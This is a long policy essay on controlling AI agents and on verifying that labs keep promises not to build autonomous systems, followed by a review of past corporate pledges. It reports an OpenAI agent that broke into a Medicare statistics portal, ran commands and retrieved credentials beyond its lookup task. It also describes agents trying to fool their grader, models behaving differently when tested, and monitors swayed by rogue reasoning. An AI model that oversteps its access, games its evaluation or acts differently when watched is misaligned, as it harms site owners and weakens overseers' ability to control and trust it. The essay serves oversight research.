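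There is less evidence on how much useful work the controls prevent. OpenAI's estimate of the cost of monitoring covers only computing power. Microsoft's new analytics for Agent 365 measure what agents cost, how often they succeed and how many hours of work they assist with, according to Nex Panamá. If the analytics count it as a failure when an agent correctly stops at a rule, customers who compare success rates will favour agents that get round the rule. Microsoft could avoid this by counting correct stops separately.

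### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to look up public statistics broke into an Australian government website. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI trains its models on such questions to teach them to find and analyse published information.

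The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It copied internal files and statistics and wrote a small file to the server.

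OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It first told the agency by email that it had no evidence of access to credentials, but in late September it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. OpenAI's models had also accessed systems at three other Australian agencies, including one through an exposed access key.

The case is imperfect evidence about products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened during internal training and evaluation, and the model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. But the website was real, and the task was the kind that customers give agents every day. Nobody had asked this agent to break into anything, unlike in the hacking exercise that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

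Most of the controls above would have done little to stop it:

- A permission to read government statistics sites would have included this one, since it was a sensible place to look. The agent got in through the public page.
- A spending cap wouldn't have mattered, because the attack cost nothing.
- An approval rule for irreversible steps might not have applied to reading files. It would have needed to cover running commands on someone else's server.
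- A log existed, but OpenAI didn't document the breach until about 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after a review of billions of runs.

A working duty to stop would have prevented the breach. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model had difficulty getting the information and then took unauthorised actions. The model should have answered that it couldn't find the figures in public sources. Of the five controls, the duty to stop depends most on how the developer trained the model, which is awkward for Suleyman's view that containment should come before alignment.

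OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that an alarm now goes off if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he said this had let the company notify New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access. That is much faster than the three months Services Australia had to wait, though the alarm evidently didn't prevent the access. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had checked hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. If that search was thorough, such breaches aren't inevitable, but Anthropic conducted it itself.

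### Models that Microsoft sells but did not train

The duty to stop depends on training, so it matters who trained the model. Microsoft will train only its own models on the draft Code, but many of the models behind its agents come from other companies. Spataro describes a setting called Auto that picks a model for each task by balancing quality, speed and cost. Employees can also choose OpenAI or Anthropic models if their organisation allows it. Foundry will offer OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and Microsoft plans to add Meta's latest models.

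Once Microsoft has trained a model on the Code, the dental company's agent might switch from that model to a rival's, and the company might not notice. The agent's budget, approvals and identity could stay the same because software outside the model enforces them, but its behaviour when a supplier refused an order could change because that comes from the model's training. People might also be able to read less of the agent's reasoning with the rival's model, since the Code's rule about understandable reasoning binds only MAI models.

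Other developers' models have their own rules. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on its constitution. Some of these models may accept correction better than Microsoft's do.

Refusing to sell these models would be expensive. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company, reported that Microsoft had committed to investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. Microsoft could instead keep selling the models but set a condition for its most independent products. It could run the tests it has planned for MAI models on every model in Copilot, publish the results, and bar any model from Autopilot if it didn't stop when a person or a rule required it to.

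## Could outsiders check that a company is not building such systems?

If Microsoft tested every model in Copilot and published the results, customers would learn more about its products but nothing about what its research department is building. A red line on autonomy also covers systems that customers will never use, so outsiders would need some way to find out whether such systems exist.

### Why absence is hard to show

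No single log could prove that a company is following its rules, although one showing a model starting an unapproved training run would prove a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, divides verification between states into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. This division works equally well for a single company. Companies that let outsiders in have so far mostly let them check what the company itself declares.

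Even for declared work, an inspector can usually read only a sample. If a share *p* of a company's agent sessions break a rule, the chance that an inspector who reads *n* randomly chosen sessions finds nothing wrong is

$$P(\text{no violation found}) = (1-p)^n$$

If one session in 1,000 breaks the rule, an inspector who samples 3,000 sessions has about a 5% chance of finding no violations. A clean sample of that size is therefore good evidence that violations are rarer than one in 1,000, but a company that runs a million sessions a month could still have several hundred violations a month. That might be tolerable for a rule on small purchases, but even one unapproved copy of a frontier model might not be.

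Software also leaves few outward signs. A uranium enrichment plant contains equipment with few other uses, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and the same chips can do both. The four capabilities are even harder to check for, because an approved training run and an unapproved one may use identical code.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it notices a test, so a model that accepts shutdown only in tests will get the same score as one that always accepts it.

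### Tests of released and internal models

The simplest method is to test the finished model. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 included long-horizon autonomy and the subversion of oversight.

Such tests can establish that a model can copy itself, because testers can watch it succeed. Testers learn less when a model fails, because it may be able to do more than it did in the test. They also can't tell from the results how the company made the model, because a model that people designed and one that its predecessor designed could give the same answers to every question.

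Tests just before release also come too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also interfere with its successor's training long before either model reached the public.

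Testing internal models closes part of this gap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models at the time, including raw chains of thought. Testing these models suits the red lines better, but evaluators depend on each company to identify its most capable model. They also can't learn from the model alone how staff use it or whether the company's monitors cover everywhere it runs.

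### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to its staff and systems. Amodei proposed them in September 2026, and Altman promised the same "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with access of this kind. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, but it may ask METR to remove narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

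Good access lets outsiders use a company's own evidence to contradict it. Before that announcement, METR had begun an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. In August, Anthropic had said that it didn't believe its models had reached its threshold for AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Months before, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

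Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a legitimate worry because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could do that. Later reports should be easier to check if Anthropic applies its narrower October terms to them.

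Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, and Krell replies that those banks get whole teams. He has a point about coverage, because six capable people can investigate a suspicion in depth, but they would have to know about every project to confirm that none is forbidden.

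Money can also compromise evaluators. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Accenture, another of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, is less financially independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

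### What OpenAI has allowed

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack under much tighter conditions and found that most of the agents were trying to learn about or fool their grader. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave the three investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited them to the week of the attack, although the wider episode lasted two months. AI systems read most of the records for the investigators, and Wijk described these systems as "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them.

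On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give most of the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
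| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by rewards | The first assessment covers that run only, with access that OpenAI has agreed to |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | It has six weeks, and may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

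This access is less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that the industry has no standards yet for such work. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI gave assessors access voluntarily, but concludes that it fell short of Altman's commitment.

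The restriction on what Transluce can publish is the most serious one for the red lines. A company would probably have a forbidden system as an internal-only model first, so Transluce could find one and be unable to tell the public. It would still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where it can also take complaints about access, but that committee would then be the only check.

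### Records of computing use

Evaluators who see only what a company shows them can't rule out a hidden project. But training a large model takes many chips running for months, and chips use electricity. Baker and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much computing a data centre does and comparing it with what its operator declares.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, and the laboratory's records account for 97% of that time, 648,000 chip-hours are unexplained, enough to run 300 chips for the whole period. That is too few chips to train a frontier model from scratch, but a team could use them to do a good deal of further training on an existing model, including training it to act more independently. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands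 of chips for several months, so those methods would not cover this project.

An inspector also needs to check that the company did the work it declared, and one way is to repeat part of it. The company saves a copy of the model at intervals, along with the data and code it used in between. The inspector picks an interval at random, reruns the work on trusted chips, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. A company that had secretly used other data would struggle to produce matching records, but researchers still need better ways to detect code and data designed to fool this check.

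Cryptography can help keep a company's plans confidential. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A company could give the inspector the hash of its approved training plan before a run, and the inspector could later confirm that the company had followed that plan without the plan becoming public.

Some verification could be built into chips, which might log their activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. For now, it faces unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as suppliers that the other side doesn't trust. Companies might also have to replace insecure chips. Devices that intercept data passing between chips could be easier to add to existing equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both methods until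 research is much further along, and warn that governments could abuse them to steal secrets or concentrate power.

Even perfect chip records would be of little use for checking autonomy. They can show that a run took place, how large it was and what data it used, but not whether a person or a model came up with the idea for it.

### Research logs and the people who know

Research logs include the instructions staff gave, the agents' working notes, the experiments they ran and the changes they made to code. An inspector could use them to see, at least in part, whether an agent was carrying out a researcher's idea or its own.

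A laboratory with tens of thousands of agents working at once produces far more logs than a person could read. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests letting an AI system read confidential material and report only a result that reveals no secrets, which it rates as moderately feasible within one to four years. The AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation were too easily persuaded, which is a reason for caution. Logs also cover only the tools that keep them, and an agent trying to escape notice might use something else.

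Employees can reveal things that logs do not record. The same paper rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, and Baker and colleagues also consider them the methods closest to being ready. But their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will be in a position to notice a violation, so these methods become less effective as the risk from self-improvement grows.

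Protection for whistleblowers is also patchy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from 2025, protects employees of frontier developers who report certain serious dangers, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who launches training runs might not qualify. And it is hard to report that a company has broken its pledge if the company never defined what it pledged.

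### Auditing one rule

Suppose an auditor has to confirm that, over the past year, no model at a laboratory trained its successor without human approval. The auditor would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of all training runs and the chips each used | Which runs the laboratory declares | Runs missing from the list |
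| Power and usage readings from the data centres | Whether the list accounts for the chips' work | Small runs within the margin of error |
| Launch records from the software that assigns chips | Which account started each run, and when | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |
| Signed approvals, with reasons | Who agreed to each run, and whether they did so beforehand | Whether they understood it |
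| Hashes and version histories of code and data | Whether the run followed the approved plan | Whether the plan was sensible |
| Agents' transcripts | Which parts a model proposed, chose or changed | Work outside the tools that keep transcripts |
| Requests that the approver refused or sent back | Whether approval was ever in doubt | Why nobody refused, if nobody did |

The auditor would also have to decide what counts as a model having "trained its successor". If a model writes most of the examples its successor learns from, or decides which of the successor's answers to reward, it has done much of the training even if an engineer started the run. The list should therefore record what each model contributed to the next.

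A laboratory could have all these records in order and still have lost control of the process. In January, say, the head of training reads a 30-page plan for each run, questions the engineers and takes two days to decide. By June, an AI model writes the plans, adds a one-page summary and recommends a decision, and 40 requests arrive each week. By September, the laboratory has a standing approval for any run that uses fewer than a set number of chips and passes an automated check written by a model. Each change saves time, and a named person's signature is on file at every stage.

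Some of this is visible in the records. If it takes 45 minutes to read a plan properly, 40 plans a week take 30 hours, so the auditor would know that one person with other duties wasn't reading them all. The auditor could also compare the times of each request and signature, look for reasons copied from the model's summary, and ask the approver to explain five randomly chosen runs without notes. It would also help to know how many requests came back with changes.

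The standing approval is harder to judge. Someone approved the runs only by approving the rule that allows them, and the same arrangement is acceptable when a cloud service adds copies of a model at midnight. An auditor can only report that the standing approval exists, unless the pledge requires a separate decision for each run above a certain size.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest outsiders have come to such an audit. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that human researchers remained in control and that most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. But METR set out to estimate how fast research was going and why, and a finding that people are generally in charge is weaker than a check that they approved every run.

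### What governments have arranged

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This would cover an agent that copied itself to a stranger's server or took over that server's computing power, but not a model that trained its successor on the company's own machines, because that access would be expected.

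The accord is voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor. States have begun to fill some of these gaps. California's registry of AI auditors addresses who does the audits, and Illinois's audit law makes outside review a legal requirement. How much these measures help in checking the red lines depends on the standard auditors use. If that standard is the company's own safety framework, an auditor of Microsoft or OpenAI would have nothing to check on systems that set their own goals, because neither framework has a threshold for them.

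In a lawsuit, courts can compel a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. But courts use these powers late. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The European Commission has the widest standing powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, ask for access to source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks. However,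 the Act covers models on the European market and exempts research and development before a model reaches that market, so it might not apply to a system that a company kept for its own researchers.

None of these arrangements asks whether a company has kept a promise not to build something, and they bear on the four capabilities unevenly:

| Arrangement | Capabilities it is most likely to bring to light | Includes Microsoft? |
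| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Self-improvement | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Hidden goals and attempts to evade control | No |
| White House accord | Copying or taking computing power through unexpected access | Not among the companies the White House named |
| EU AI Act | Copying and training other models, once a model is on the European market | Yes |

### What Microsoft has agreed to

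Microsoft accepts some outside scrutiny in Europe. It is subject to the AI Act and has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control. Under its Seoul commitments, however, it judges its own safeguards.

Microsoft has made no public pledge to match Altman's or Amodei's on embedded evaluators. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not Microsoft, as its partners in trial risk assessments. Suleyman favours outside rules in general. In September he told CNBC that "regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word", according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman backs AI safety debate*, and he described standards bodies that involve the public and Congress as the normal next step. Microsoft's AI chief therefore speaks most firmly about what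 not to build, while the company faces less outside scrutiny than its main rivals, at least of its research.

Microsoft would not need to wait for a law to give an evaluator the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. It could start with the approvals, launch records and transcripts for one MAI model. It is also unusually well placed to help check other companies, because it rents them computing capacity and has its own records of how much they use. With a customer's consent, an auditor could compare those records with the customer's list of training runs. No outside provider has such records for models that Microsoft trains in its own data centres, so an auditor would have to install meters or rely on the electricity company's bills.

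## Have technology companies kept voluntary prohibitions before?

Outsiders can't yet check most of what a company promises about its own research, so they have to judge a red line partly by how companies have treated earlier ones. Since 2018, six American companies have made seven prominent promises not to build, sell or allow something. Google's covered weapons and surveillance; IBM's, Amazon's and Microsoft's covered face recognition for police; OpenAI's covered military use; and Anthropic made two. The promises can be compared by what the company ruled out, how clearly it did so, who could check, what keeping the promise meant giving up, and what happened.

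### Google on weapons and surveillance

In 2017, Google began helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract. Days later, it published a set of principles for its AI work, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

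Google promised not to "design or deploy" four kinds of AI:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The rule on weapons was fairly clear, but the others left Google a lot of discretion. It would still build something with a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and its surveillance rule relied on international norms that governments have never agreed on. Even Project Maven is hard to classify under these rules, because software that labels vehicles in drone footage isn't a weapon, and whether it directly helps to injure people depends on how an officer uses the labels.

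Google reviewed its own projects, so the main check beyond that review was the possibility that employees would object again. The promise did affect Google's decisions at first. In October 2018, it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. Employees had less influence by 2024, when Google dismissed about 50 people over protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

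On 4 February 2025, Google removed its 2018 list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but they rule out no kind of product. In April 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #166* that Google had signed a contract allowing the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its AI, and had agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request. He is a harsh critic of the deal, but under the 2018 list Google would at least have had to explain such a contract.

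Suleyman and his co-founders obtained a similar promise when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Google agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The promise was part of a private deal, so outsiders had even less basis for holding Google to it.

### Face recognition for police

In June 2020, amid nationwide protests over a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd, three US companies limited their face recognition business over four days. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon barred police for a year from using the face comparison feature of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, and hoped that Congress would use the time to pass rules. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

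The facial recognition promises from Amazon, Microsoft and IBM were all narrower than the headlines suggested. Amazon made an exception for groups that look for missing children, and its limit didn't affect Rekognition's other features, such as spotting weapons in photographs. Microsoft's promise didn't cover federal agencies or foreign police. IBM's applied only to "general-purpose" facial recognition, so its scope depended on how that term was defined.

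These promises were unusually easy to check, because the customers are public bodies that publish contracts and answer requests for information. In 2023, journalists found that IBM had won a British government contract worth about £54.7 million to build a system that matches photographs and fingerprints for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that this was consistent with its 2020 promise, since the system wasn't general-purpose and wasn't for mass surveillance. That may be literally true, but many readers of the 2020 letter would have assumed that IBM had stopped helping police match faces. In January 2024, the US Justice Department's list of its AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon said that it had not waived its limit for anyone. The list and Amazon's statement could both be true if the FBI was using the software to find objects rather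 than to match faces.

In 2021, Amazon indefinitely extended its moratorium on police use of its face recognition software. In 2024, Microsoft added a rule that US police departments may not use the OpenAI models on its cloud service for face recognition. Neither company appears to have lifted its limit since, and Congress has not passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for. Keeping these promises has cost the companies little. Microsoft said in 2020 that it did not sell face recognition to US police, and Amazon had only a few known police customers. Police forces kept buying face recognition from specialist firms such as Clearview AI.

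### OpenAI on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models, alongside weapons development. This was the most plainly worded of the seven prohibitions. Only OpenAI could enforce the policy against its customers, but the policy was public, and a contract with a defence ministry is hard to hide for long.

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI published a rewritten policy that still banned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. It said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. After journalists noticed the deletion two days later, OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve defences against drones. In June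 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for removing its ban on military use, because the ban would have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to schedule appointments. It could have made that case beforehand and named the military work it wanted to do. Instead, it removed a clear ban in what looked like a routine edit, when it was beginning to want military customers.

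### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, its first, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety standards. The trigger was fairly clear because the policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, but Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic also judged its own compliance.

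Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also doubted that any company could implement some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

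Anthropic never announced a pause under the old promise, so nobody saw how it would have behaved once keeping the promise became a serious burden. It did accept smaller burdens under the same policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and with filters to block help with biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By the time it postponed training its next model late in 2026, it no longer had such a promise.

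### Anthropic and the Department of War

On the day the new policy took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, to discuss two other limits, which Anthropic kept.

Staff at the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since 2025) had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 on terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person in control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these terms as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Department used the model, so only the Department could check for violations.

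In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. At the February meeting, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

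The penalties went well beyond losing a customer. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. In March, the Department designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. The Department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's objection that the Department was banning contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

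Anthropic sued over each designation, and the two courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" compromises a national security system | The risk that "any person" sabotages or manipulates a system |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on four of five claims | 25 September 2026, for the Department, 2–1 |
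| Effect | An injunction blocks the wider ban | The Department may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |
| What comes next | Axios reported in August that the government was likely to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She found that officials' behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security. Just after the ban, the Department was still negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

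The majority in Washington decided that the question turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges accepted that the company probably had noble intentions. But because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, they thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter the model to refuse work the Department considered authorised. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement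 of restrictions" as a risk of this kind.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin thought it was punishing the company for speaking out. The Washington majority concluded, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. If the majority is right, the company would have lost the business even if it had kept quiet.

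The majority's reasoning could also apply to limits on autonomy, such as the rule in Microsoft's draft Code that a model must stop when its authorisation expires. A military buyer might want an agent to keep working after it loses contact with its operators. Nobody in government has raised this about Microsoft, and the company expects to make some allowances for national security customers. But if the ruling stands, a company could lose defence work for building a restriction into its model.

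On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

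Anthropic directly lost a contract worth up to $200 million over two years. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company estimates its lost business in the billions, though it is suing the government and so has reason to estimate high. The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November. Nine months after the ultimatum, it still had both limits.

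### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

These seven promises are well known partly because companies dropped them or fought over them, so they are a biased sample. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring every company that signed the same document. In 2023 and 2024, the Biden White House persuaded 16 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, sharing information about risks, and marking AI-made images and audio.

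Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording wherever they could. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever these showed that the company had done what it promised. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%.

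| Company | Score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Inflection | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the scores they describe for individual companies average 17%. Companies did best on marking AI-made images and audio, with an average of 92%. Companies that made no such models passed automatically, which raised the average. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

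The study measures how well companies documented their efforts, so its scores don't prove much about whether they kept their word. A company that guards its weights well but prefers not to describe how could score low without breaking its word, since only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with a child-safety charity, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse there.

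It also covers duties to act rather than prohibitions, so it bears on red lines only indirectly. On the individual questions, though, companies were most reliable where the promise matched what they would have wanted to do anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company showed that it helped citizens to understand AI.

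*MIT Technology Review* had made a simpler check in 2024 by asking the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, but Inflection, Suleyman's former company, did not. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more progress on testing and on marking AI-made content than on sharing information.

### The Asilomar rules

Biologists have done better than most of these companies. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the halt with rules that required riskier experiments to have stronger containment, such as sealed cabinets or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The rules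 prohibited a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous microbes.

The rules had only the profession's support until 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned them into guidelines and required grant recipients to follow them. Universities set up committees to review experiments in advance. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel without the required approval, and he lost federal research money as a result.

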